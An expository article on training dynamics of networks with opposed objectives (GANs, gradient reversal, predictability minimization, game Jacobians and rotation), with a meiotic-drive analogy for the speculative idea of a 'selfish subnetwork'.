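# Jointly trained networks with opposed objectives, and what real conflict inside a trained system looks like

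## Losses, training and the question of conflict inside a network

Most neural networks learn by lowering a single number. Some less common systems train two or more networks together, each with its own number to lower, and in some of these, whatever improves one network's number worsens the other's. The best-known example is generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images resembling those in a given collection. Researchers have built such systems since about 1990 and know a good deal about how they go wrong. Their experience is relevant to a more speculative question. Some writers on AI safety have asked whether part of an ordinary network, with only one number to lower, could come to work against the rest of it.

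### One network, one loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, passes it through a series of layers that multiply and add, and returns an output. Large networks have billions of parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs are good, so someone first has to define a measure of "good" that a computer can calculate. This number is called the loss, or objective, and by convention lower is better. A reward, or an objective that training raises, is the same thing with the sign reversed.

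A network with one parameter is enough to show a step of training. Let the parameter be w and the output w times the input. The training data consist of one example, with input 2 and right answer 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as w rises. It equals 4(2w − 6), which is −16 at w = 1. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves w in the opposite direction to the gradient, by the size of the gradient times the learning rate, a constant the engineer picks. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92, close to the ideal value of 3, and the loss to about 0.03. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would have overshot to w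 = 5.8 and raised the loss to about 31.

Training a real network uses the same procedure with more parameters. The gradient is a list with one slope for each parameter, and each step changes all the parameters at once. Backpropagation computes the list by working backwards from the loss through the layers. Usually each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the slopes are estimates. They also describe the loss only at the current parameter values, and the procedure does not take later steps into account.

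Under a broad range of conditions, gradient descent finds a local minimum, a setting of the parameters that no small change improves, though not always the best possible one. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, call this guarantee the cornerstone of deep learning. It depends on the network having a single loss. Every parameter moves in whatever direction lowers that loss, and no parameter has a separate loss of its own.

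### Two networks, two losses

In joint training, one process updates two or more components, and each component's loss depends on the parameters of the others. A component is a set of parameters with its own objective. Sometimes components share parameters, and each is then a role with its own objective. Each component can change only its own part of the system, though its loss also depends on the others. For this reason, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks, describes such training as a game rather than an optimization problem.

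When two components train together on opposed losses, each can follow its gradient correctly at every step without either loss falling. Suppose one component has a single parameter x and the loss (x − y)², while the other has a single parameter y and the loss −(x − y)². The first loss falls as x approaches y, and the second falls as y moves away from x. Start at x = 0 and y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. The first component's step moves x to 0.2, which by itself would have lowered its loss from 1 to 0.64. The second component's step moves y to 1.2, which by itself would have lowered its loss from −1 to −1.44. Because the two steps happen together, the gap between x and y stays at 1 and neither loss changes. After a thousand such steps, x is at 200, y is at 201, and both losses are where they began.

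In game theory, each player in a game chooses a strategy, and the players' choices together determine the payoff each one receives. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of that field, sorts games by their payoffs. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. (Any other constant total would work as well, because adding a fixed amount to a payoff doesn't change anyone's best choice.) Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, and so is the chase between x and y. Researchers also call such a contest a minimax game, because one player minimizes the number that the other maximizes. In a common-payoff game all players receive the same payoff and do best by cooperating, but Murphy notes that it can be hard to work out how much each player contributed to the shared result.

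Most situations lie between these extremes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls them mixed-motive games, and argues that machine learning has focused too much on pure conflict, especially between two players, partly because two-player zero-sum games are tractable. The standard example of a mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners, questioned separately, can each keep silent or betray the other. If both keep silent, they serve one year each, and if both betray, they serve three. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the silent one serves five years.

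A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal chances, which gives each an average payoff of zero. A player who favors one move can be exploited. Against someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both prisoners to betray each other, since betraying shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other one does. Both would be better off if they both stayed silent, so an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

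Even when an equilibrium exists, players who learn as they go may never reach it. John Nash showed in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium, provided that players may randomize. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023) that no learning process meeting a short list of minimal requirements reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. When the players are neural networks, an equilibrium may not even exist, because their losses have a more irregular shape than Nash's theorem allows. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore use the weaker notion of a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by a small change to its own parameters. It is the closest equivalent in a game to a local minimum in ordinary training.

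### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

The suspicion that a single trained network might contain a conflict owes a lot to biology. *Selfish migrants*, a study of gene spread in mice, explains that most genes become more common by helping the organism that carries them survive and breed. Meiosis, the process that makes sperm and eggs, normally keeps a gene's success tied to the organism's. An animal has two versions of most genes, and each has an even chance of ending up in any given sperm or egg. Some stretches of DNA get more than this 50% share by disabling or outcompeting the sperm, eggs or spores that lack them, and so can spread through a population without helping their carriers, or even while harming them. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known cases.

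The best-studied example is the t haplotype of the house mouse, a large block of linked genes that biologists discovered in 1927. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, a male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the block, but the block acts as both poison and antidote, damaging the tails of the sperm that lack it and sparing those that carry it. Presgraves and colleagues report that between 90% and 100% of his offspring then inherit the block. The poison and antidote have to stay together, because a chromosome with only the poison would disable all the sperm, including those that carry it, as *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* points out. *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive* lists lost fertility among the usual harms of drive in males, and mice with two copies of the t haplotype die early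 or are sterile, depending on the variant. These harms keep the block from taking over, and in wild populations between none and about 30% of mice carry it.

Some writers ask whether parts of a trained network could do the same. Such a part, a hypothetical "selfish subnetwork", would persist or grow during training while making the whole network's loss worse. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post from the AI safety research programme MATS, uses toy models of evolution to argue that some conflict survives even among parts that selection has bound into one individual. Its author hopes to apply the account to circuits, groups of units that do a job together, inside Anthropic's language model Claude. The post contains no experiment on a network, and its author calls it an elaborate metaphor whose mathematics is still to come. The analogy also has an obvious gap, because the t haplotype can spread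 by a route that bypasses the mouse's health, and it is unclear what the corresponding route would be for parameters that all follow the slope of one loss.

### Conflicts that engineers wrote down

Biologists had trouble detecting meiotic drive. Presgraves and colleagues explain that a driver is easy to miss if its effect is weak, if other genes suppress it, or if it has already spread to every member of the population, leaving no rival to compare it with. The first cases found were conspicuous because they skewed the sex ratio or happened to sit next to a gene for a visible trait, so they may not be representative. Selfish subnetworks are harder to look for because there is no agreed first case to learn from.

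Engineered systems with opposed objectives help here because their designers wrote the objectives down, so nobody has to infer the conflict from odd behaviour. An experimenter can read both losses in the code, freeze one component while the other goes on learning, weaken one of the losses, and record what happens. Presgraves and colleagues recommend a similar order of work for genomes: study the drivers whose mechanism is understood, find out what traces they leave, then search for those traces elsewhere. The comparison with ordinary networks is limited because most engineered systems keep their components in separate networks with separate losses. An ordinary network lacks this separation, and a trace that comes from conflict in an engineered system may have a harmless cause in an ordinary one.

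Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of system. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into an output such as an image, with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training moves the discriminator's parameters towards correct estimates and the generator's parameters towards producing images that the discriminator gets wrong. Actor-critic pairs are used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards instead of right answers. The actor chooses actions, the critic predicts how much reward will follow, and in many versions the actor's parameters move towards actions for which the critic predicts high reward. This is the mildest of the four cases because the two losses are typically complementary, as Pfau and Vinyals (2016) observe in *Connecting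 Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, but problems arise when the critic's predictions are wrong. A curiosity-driven agent contains a network that predicts what will happen next, and the agent receives high reward where that prediction fails. In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

Self-play is the oldest of these designs to involve an opponent. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, dates learning programs that played against themselves to 1959. In Schmidhuber's 1990 curiosity design, one network maximized the prediction error that a second network minimized. Predictability minimization followed in 1991. In this method, a network learns to encode data in features that a second network cannot predict from one another. A 1997 design had two policies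 (a policy is the part of an agent that chooses its actions) bet against each other on the outcome of experiments, and the loser paid the winner.

The idea became widely popular only after Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained a generator and a discriminator together and named the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Schmidhuber maintains that GANs are a special case of the 1990 design, in which the agent receives no input and the world returns a single bit indicating whether the agent's output belongs to the training set. In 2016, Pfau and Vinyals treated GANs as actor-critic systems in which the actor cannot affect the true reward. Leaving aside who deserves the credit, both mappings are reasonable, and together they suggest that failures in one kind of system may well recur in another.

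By 2025 researchers had applied the approach to language models. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to propose programming problems and to solve them, with a separate reward for each role and a program that ran the code to check the answers. Later that year, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) used the same code with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to examine, among other things, whether such training adds any reasoning ability that the original model lacked. Both rewards act on the same parameters in these language models, which makes the design much closer to an ordinary network than a GAN, where each loss trains a separate network.

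## Opposed, divergent and shared objectives

In a system of two jointly trained components, component 1 has the parameter a and the loss L₁(a, b), and component 2 has the parameter b and the loss L₂(a, b). Training moves a to lower L₁ and b to lower L₂. One can test whether the components conflict by comparing the direction b moves with the direction it would move if training adjusted it to lower L₁ instead.

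Objectives are shared if L₁ = L₂. Suppose both losses are (a + b − 6)². For any a, both are lowest at b = 6 − a, so giving component 1 control of b would change nothing.

Two objectives are opposed if L₁ = −L₂, exactly or nearly, so that improving one worsens the other. Let L₁ = ab and L₂ = −ab, where component 2 controls b. At a = 2, L₁ falls as b falls and L₂ falls as b rises, so every step in b would be reversed if component 1 controlled it instead. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2019), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, point out that the original GAN satisfies L₁ = −L₂ exactly, but that the generator loss most people use in practice does not. The definition includes "nearly" to cover that loss, which still falls when the discriminator mistakes more fakes for real images.

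Objectives that are neither opposed nor shared are divergent. Suppose one component trains a to lower L₁ = (a + b − 6)² + a², and another trains b to lower L₂ = (a + b − 6)² + b². Both losses favor a sum near 6, but each also penalizes the size of its own component's parameter. At a = b = 1, raising b lowers both losses. At a = 2 and b = 3, raising b lowers L₁ and raises L₂. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome is worse for both components than an available alternative. Training settles at a = b = 2, where each loss is 8, although each would be 7.2 at a = b = 2.4.

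These formulas don't always predict how training will behave. If L₁ = a² − b² and L₂ = b² − a², the losses are exact opposites, yet each component just shrinks its own parameter to zero, regardless of the other. Gidel and colleagues class games that split up in this way as purely cooperative. In the divergent example, the two losses move a and b exactly as gradient descent on the single loss (a + b − 6)² + a² + b² would, because the a² term has no slope in b and the b² term has none in a. Someone who saw only the updates could not tell whether the system had two losses or one. Training behavior depends on how each component's slope changes with the other's parameters, and the game Jacobian contains this information.

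### Layers and units as players

Any neural network can be described as a game among its own parts. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) treats each unit of a network as a player that chooses its incoming weights. All units share the same loss, which is the loss of the whole network. Balduzzi used this description to adapt theorems about games and show how fast gradient descent converges in a common type of image network.

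With a squared-error loss and a network that only multiplies and adds, each unit fits whatever the others leave over. Suppose the right answer is 6 and two units contribute 2 and 3, so the output is 1 too low. To correct the error alone, the first unit would have to contribute 6 − 3 = 3, or the second 6 − 2 = 4. If both made their corrections in one step, the output would be 7, which is 1 too high. Their updates interfere even though their losses are identical, and smaller steps would prevent the overshoot.

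The networks in Balduzzi's proof also contain gates. A unit outputs zero when its inputs sum to a negative number, and it receives no update while inactive. Some units become permanently inactive and survive training without contributing anything. People imagine this trait in a selfish subnetwork, but these units survive because no gradient reaches them. Balduzzi considers the problem mild because these networks still outperform the alternatives.

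*Dynamic Game Theoretic Neural Optimizer* (Liu, Chen and Theodorou, 2021) treats each whole layer as a player. It calls this a coalition game because all the layers share one objective, and uses it to design a training method in which each layer's update takes the other layers into account. The method converged better than existing methods on image classification. Strictly, each layer also has a penalty on the size of its own parameters, so the losses have the same form as the divergent example above. Ordinary training handles them in the same way, by lowering one total.

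Describing the parts of an ordinary network as players in a game doesn't create conflict between them. The game is a common-payoff game, and the description doesn't change any training step. A selfish subnetwork would need something that acted as a separate loss, which the description doesn't add.

### Interference, competition and inhibition

Engineers often train one network on several tasks by adding up the tasks' losses. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two tasks' gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees (a negative cosine). They say that this is not harmful in itself, because the average of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. It becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task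 less than expected from its slope and hurts the other task more.

Their remedy, gradient surgery, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. Suppose a network has two parameters and the tasks' gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), and a small step against it improves the first task and leaves the second unchanged. Surgery changes the gradients to (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new sum is (1, 2), and a small step against it improves both tasks. In reinforcement learning on many tasks, the method beat earlier ones by more than 30 percentage points. In theory, though, it can stop short of the best solution where the two gradients are exactly opposite. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that the method has no clear objective at each step and depends on handling the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the "conflicting"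 part is not always right.

Interference of this kind is a disagreement between terms of one loss. Every shared parameter moves to lower the sum, and no part of the network trains for one task at the expense of another. (A language model that plays two roles is a harder case, because each role's reward depends on what the other role does.)

Circuits can also compete to lower the same loss. In the earlier example of the shared loss (a + b − 6)², if both parameters start at zero and a learns three times as fast as b, training ends at a = 4.5 and b = 1.5. The faster parameter contributes most of the sum, and b stops growing because no error is left to correct. Researchers describe a similar contest in grokking, where a network that has memorized its training data later switches to a general solution. One circuit may displace another entirely, but it does so by reducing the loss they share.

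Inhibition acts while a network runs, not while it learns. *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits* (Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues, 2026) models brain circuits in which some neurons excite their neighbors and others suppress them. If the two neurons in every pair influenced each other equally, the circuit's activity would settle by lowering a single quantity, its energy. Real neurons influence each other unequally, so the model gives each neuron its own energy and treats the neurons as selfish agents moving toward a Nash equilibrium. These objectives differ by the formulas above, but the neurons change only their activity, while the connection strengths stay fixed. Inhibition also helps a circuit sharpen small differences between its inputs, so training on a single loss could produce it for that benefit alone.

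### Gradient reversal

Domain-adversarial training puts real opposition inside what looks like one network. Suppose an engineer has film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and wants a classifier that also works on book reviews, which have no labels. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) look for features that reveal a reviewer's opinion but not whether the review is about a film or a book. Their network has a feature extractor that turns each review into a list of numbers, a label predictor that guesses the opinion from those numbers, and a domain classifier that guesses the type of product.

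In each training step, reviews of both kinds pass through the extractor, and the two classifiers make their guesses. Backpropagation then computes the slopes of the label loss and the domain loss, and each classifier moves its parameters to lower its own loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the extractor and the domain classifier. This layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass but flips the sign of the slopes on the backward pass. If raising a feature would raise the domain loss at a rate of 0.5, the extractor receives −0.5 and moves to raise that feature instead of lowering it. The extractor therefore lowers the label loss minus λ times the domain loss, where the constant λ sets the strength of the opposition.

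Ganin and colleagues call the reversal layer a "pseudo-function" because no true function returns its input unchanged and also has a slope of −1. The program therefore looks like an ordinary network minimizing a sum of losses, but its updates are not the gradient of any single loss. Someone who read only the printed loss, and not the backward pass, would miss the conflict.

In a small demonstration, the labelled data formed two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, and the unlabelled data formed the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. A network with reversal classified both sets perfectly. The same network without it did well on the original crescents but made mistakes on the rotated ones.

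*Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) models the system as a three-player game and examines whether it reduces to a two-player zero-sum game. As given, the losses of the extractor and the domain classifier are divergent, because they do not add up to a constant. But the domain classifier has no influence on the label loss, so its objective can be rewritten as λ times the domain loss minus the label loss without changing its updates. This is exactly opposite to the extractor's objective, so the extractor and label predictor form one side and the domain classifier the other. Training the domain classifier's parameters on the extractor's objective would reverse every one of their steps, which also shows that the two objectives are opposed.

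### Predictability minimization

In Schmidhuber's predictability minimization, an encoder turns each piece of data into a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A predictor is trained to guess each number from the others, and the encoder is trained to increase the predictor's error. The method has no separate task, such as sorting reviews, so the two losses are exact opposites (L₁ = −L₂).

This can still produce a useful code because the encoder can only compute its numbers from the data. Consider a code with two numbers. If they are always equal, the predictor can guess one from the other, and its error is zero. If they are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chances, the best guess is always 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25, the maximum possible. The encoder does best when each number varies widely and can't be predicted from the others. For eight equally common patterns, the ideal code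 is three independent binary digits. At the ideal solution, the predictor is still often wrong, but it has learned how often each digit is 1 and has nothing more to learn. On images, simple versions of the method developed edge and spot detectors like those neuroscientists had found in the visual system.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that predictability minimization was not a minimax game, only an aid to some other task. Schmidhuber replies that several of the original experiments trained the networks on the competition alone. In those experiments, the objectives were exactly opposed. If the encoder also has another task, as Goodfellow and colleagues described, its objective combines that task with the competition, as the feature extractor's objective does in gradient reversal.

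### An adversary that fails too early

In systems like these, one component's failure does not prove that the other has succeeded. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. They trained an encoder and classifier to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, and used gradient reversal to remove information about the author's race, gender or age. The race labels came from an earlier project that had inferred them from dialect and location. The two groups were equally common in each dataset, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

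During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which suggested that the information was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, but it was more accurate in every setting.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker's accuracy, encoder trained with adversary |
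|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some of the information, but accuracy on sentiment fell by 2.7 percentage points. With sentiment as the main task, the attacker predicted race with 56.0% accuracy on tweets used in the adversarial training and 59.7% on tweets that were not. Using five adversaries at once lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task at all.

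A likely reason for the gap is that the adversary was trained against an encoder that kept changing, while the attacker was trained against a frozen one. At each step, the encoder only had to defeat the current adversary, which then had to relearn. Elazar and Goldberg, who found the gap surprising, ruled out the possibility that the encoder had removed the attributes only from the tweets it trained on, because attackers could recover them from those tweets too. They also found that the tweets for which attackers consistently predicted the author's race correctly contained rarer words, which may have appeared too seldom in training for the adversary to get the encoder to remove their racial signal.

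*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, 2019) undercut part of the result a year later. It repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Most scored close to 50%, although one reached 55.1% for age on blogs. Attackers for the encoder trained without an adversary did no better on the new text, falling from 67.9% for age and 56.8% for gender to between 50% and 52%. They had learned quirks of one sample, so the gender and age results are little evidence of whether adversarial training removes a lasting trace of either attribute.

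Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the original evidence was stronger, though it all came from a single corpus. They also did not overturn the narrower finding that an adversary performing at chance can miss information that a newly trained classifier finds in the same data.

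## Why training on one loss settles and training on opposed losses can circle

At every parameter setting, an arrow shows where the next training step goes, and together these arrows form the update field. If all the parameters follow the slope of one loss, every arrow points downhill, and a path that only goes downhill cannot return to its start. If components have their own losses, there may be no single surface on which every arrow points downhill, and the arrows can lead around in a loop.

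### One loss can only fall

Suppose the steps are so small that training traces a smooth path. Each parameter then changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to it, so the loss changes at a rate equal to minus the sum of the squared slopes. With slopes of 3 and −4, for example, the loss falls at a rate of 9 + 16 = 25. The loss keeps falling until every slope is zero, where training stops. The path can't leave a point and later return to it, because the loss at that point would have to be lower than it was the first time.

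The argument still holds for steps of a fixed size if they are small enough. In the earlier one-parameter example with the loss (2w − 6)², each step multiplies the distance from w = 3 by 1 minus 8 times the learning rate. The loss therefore falls for any learning rate below 0.25, and the rate of 0.3 raised the loss because it exceeded this limit. Overshooting can make training oscillate even on a single loss, but smaller steps prevent this.

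### The game Jacobian

The game Jacobian is a matrix that records how each component's slope responds to every parameter. For two components with one parameter each, x and y, its first row lists how fast component 1's slope changes as x changes and as y changes. The second row lists the same for component 2's slope. (Some papers use the updates instead of the slopes, which reverses every sign.)

If the two components share a loss, the effect of y on the slope in x equals the effect of x on the slope in y, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The matrix is then symmetric and is called the Hessian. For the shared loss x² + y² + xy, the slopes are 2x + y and x + 2y, so the rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2). If component 1 lowers xy and component 2 lowers −xy, the slopes are y and −x, so the rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the two entries that link the components have opposite signs.

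Balduzzi and colleagues use the fact that any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. The symmetric part is the average of the matrix and its mirror image across the diagonal, and the antisymmetric part is half the difference between them. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4) is the sum of a symmetric matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 4) and an antisymmetric matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

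A game whose antisymmetric part is zero everywhere is a potential game. Training it is the same as gradient descent on a single function, the potential, even if the components' losses differ. The divergent losses (a + b − 6)² + a² and (a + b − 6)² + b² from the previous section form a potential game because their matrix, with rows (4, 2) and (2, 4), is symmetric.

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game Hamiltonian if its symmetric part is zero everywhere, a name taken from the equations for frictionless motion in physics. In such a game, the sum of the squared slopes stays constant when training steps are infinitely small, so training can't reach a point where all the slopes are zero unless it starts at one. Most games mix the two types.

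Hamiltonian games are not the same as games with opposed losses. The losses a² − b² and b² − a² from the previous section are exact opposites, but their game has no antisymmetric part, so the parameters do not circle. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives losses such as x(y − 1) and −(x − 2)y, which do not add up to a constant but form a Hamiltonian game in which the parameters circle the point (2, 1).

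The game Jacobian comes from the updates that training actually makes, so it would show the conflict in a network with a gradient reversal layer. The entries linking the feature extractor and the domain classifier have opposite signs in the two directions.

### Real and imaginary eigenvalues

Near a stationary point, where all the slopes are zero, the Jacobian's eigenvalues determine what training does. Each real eigenvalue λ has a direction along which the matrix simply multiplies vectors by λ. After time t, a displacement in that direction has been multiplied by e^(−λt), so it shrinks if λ is positive and grows if λ is negative.

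Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, p + qi and p − qi, where i is the square root of −1. In the plane belonging to each pair, the parameters rotate around the point at q radians per unit of time, and after time t their distance from it has changed by a factor of e^(−pt). They spiral inward if p is positive and circle indefinitely if p is zero. The matrix for a single loss is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues, which means the parameters do not rotate near a minimum.

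An antisymmetric part is necessary for rotation but doesn't guarantee it. In the chase described earlier, x lowers (x − y)² and y raises it, so the Jacobian has rows (2, −2) and (2, −2). This matrix has an antisymmetric part, but both its eigenvalues are zero, and the two parameters keep moving together in a straight line.

Rotation can make training very slow even when it converges. For eigenvalues p ± qi, training converges only if the step size η is less than 2p/(p² + q²). With p = 0.01 and q = 1, the limit is about 0.02, and at the best step size training takes roughly 14,000 steps to halve the distance to the stationary point. With a single real eigenvalue of 1, training would converge at any step size below 2.

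### The game on xy

In the simplest game with rotation, one component changes x to lower the product xy, and another changes y to raise it. Both slopes are zero only at (0, 0), the equilibrium. Suppose training starts at x = 1 and y = 0. Because x is positive, raising y raises the product, so y grows. Once y is positive, lowering x lowers the product, so x falls through zero and becomes negative. Raising y would then lower the product, so y starts to fall. Once y is negative too, x starts to rise, and the parameters return to where they began.

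With infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y changes at the rate x. Then x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the parameters circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. The system's eigenvalues are i and −i, and because their real parts are zero, the parameters don't move closer to the equilibrium.

On this circle, xy swings between −0.5 and 0.5 twice per lap, so neither loss can be used to measure progress. Letcher and colleagues similarly point out that a GAN's generator and discriminator losses are not useful guides to image quality.

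If both components update at once with a fixed step size, the parameters spiral outward instead of staying on a circle. With a step size of 0.1, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x. The sum of their squares becomes 1.01(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 steps, the parameters have circled the equilibrium just over one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far from it as when they started. Smaller steps slow this outward drift but don't stop it.

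If the components take turns, the second responds to the first's new position. First x becomes x − 0.1y, and then y becomes y plus 0.1 times the new x. These steps keep x² + y² − 0.1xy constant, so the parameters stay on an ellipse that is almost a circle. Starting from (1, 0), their distance from the equilibrium stays within 3% of 1, so training no longer diverges but still doesn't converge.

A small penalty on the maximizer can make even simultaneous steps converge. If y is now updated to increase xy − (g/2)y², its update includes a pull toward zero. For small g, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − ηg + η² on average, where η is the step size, so the distance shrinks exactly when g is greater than η. With η = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the distance falls from 1 to about 0.63 after 100 steps. With the same step size, the parameters keep circling at g = 0.1 and still spiral outward at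 g = 0.05.

Two components that share the convex loss x² + y² + xy settle at its minimum without circling it. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies the displacements in the two corresponding directions by 0.9 and 0.7. After 100 steps from (1, 0), the distance from the minimum is about 0.00002.

The squared terms partly explain this contrast, because they pull each parameter toward zero. If component 1 lowers x² + xy while component 2 lowers y² − xy, the parameters still rotate, but they also spiral in. Each step of size 0.1 multiplies their distance from zero by about 0.81, so they converge faster than the shared loss does along its slower direction. Rotation prevents convergence only when the inward pull is too weak for the step size.

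Sharing a loss doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. If two components are both trained to lower xy, the point (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by moving alone. But the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so training moves away from that point. One parameter grows, the other becomes more and more negative, and the loss falls without limit.

### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) showed in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* that a very small GAN has the same dynamics. In their Dirac-GAN, the only real data point is 0, and the generator always outputs its one parameter, θ. The discriminator gives a number z the score ψz, where ψ is its only parameter and a higher score means z is more likely to be fake. Training moves θ to lower f(ψθ) and ψ to raise it, where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

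Since f is an increasing function, the updates point in the same directions as those on xy, though their size varies, so θ² + ψ² stays constant when the steps are infinitely small. Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1. The discriminator's slope ψ grows, and θ moves toward the real data at 0. When θ reaches 0, the generator's output is perfect, but ψ is at its largest, so the next updates carry θ past 0. The discriminator's slope then reverses, and θ moves back toward 0 and overshoots it again from the other side.

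Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous steps move away from the equilibrium at every learning rate. In their experiments, alternating steps followed stable cycles around it. Even a generator that starts with perfect output doesn't settle if the discriminator's parameter ψ isn't zero, because nothing in the discriminator's loss moves ψ to zero.

Earlier work had proved that GAN training converges near an equilibrium if the real and generated data are spread throughout the space of possible data. Real images probably don't meet this condition, because nearly all random arrangements of pixels look like noise, and photographs may occupy only a thin surface within the space. The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case, with all its data at one point. Mescheder and colleagues add that if the data are spread out but lie close to such a surface, the eigenvalues are almost purely imaginary, so convergence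 is slow.

Their remedy is the penalty from the xy game. In the Dirac-GAN, it adds (γ/2)ψ² to the discriminator's loss, and any positive γ makes training converge if the steps are small enough. At γ = 1, the rotation near the equilibrium disappears. In a full-sized GAN, the corresponding zero-centered gradient penalty raises the discriminator's loss more the more its output changes when an image changes slightly. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training general GANs with this penalty, applied to either real or generated images, converges. The proof covers only training that starts near an equilibrium and assumes that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly.

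Mescheder and colleagues also list instance noise and consensus optimization as convergent. Instance noise adds random noise to the real and generated examples, and consensus optimization adds a term that lowers the sum of the squared slopes. Ordinary GAN training can fail to converge. The Wasserstein GAN, which limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change, can also fail to converge if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps for each generator step. WGAN-GP, a common version with a different gradient penalty, failed on the Dirac-GAN. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP works in practice, so a method that fails on this example can still be useful.

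Researchers still use this kind of analysis. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) assesses local convergence by the real parts of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) studies a high-dimensional model that separates into two-by-two problems, and tests the stability of each using the trace and determinant of its Jacobian.

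### Damping the rotation

Balduzzi and colleagues introduced symplectic gradient adjustment, which uses the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian to correct the updates. It multiplies the list of slopes by the transpose of that part and adds a multiple of the result to the original slopes. In the xy game, the slopes are (y, −x) and the correction is a multiple of (x, y). Subtracting this correction moves the parameters straight toward the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1 and a multiple of 1, each full update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.906, so a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100 steps.

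In a potential game the antisymmetric part is zero, so the adjustment leaves ordinary gradient descent unchanged. Consensus optimization uses the whole Jacobian, so it changes gradient descent even in a potential game. Letcher and colleagues show that it can converge to the maximum of a single loss it should be minimizing. The adjustment needs about two extra backpropagation passes per step. In their test on a GAN trained to reproduce points from 16 clusters, simultaneous gradient descent failed completely and the adjusted version converged quickly.

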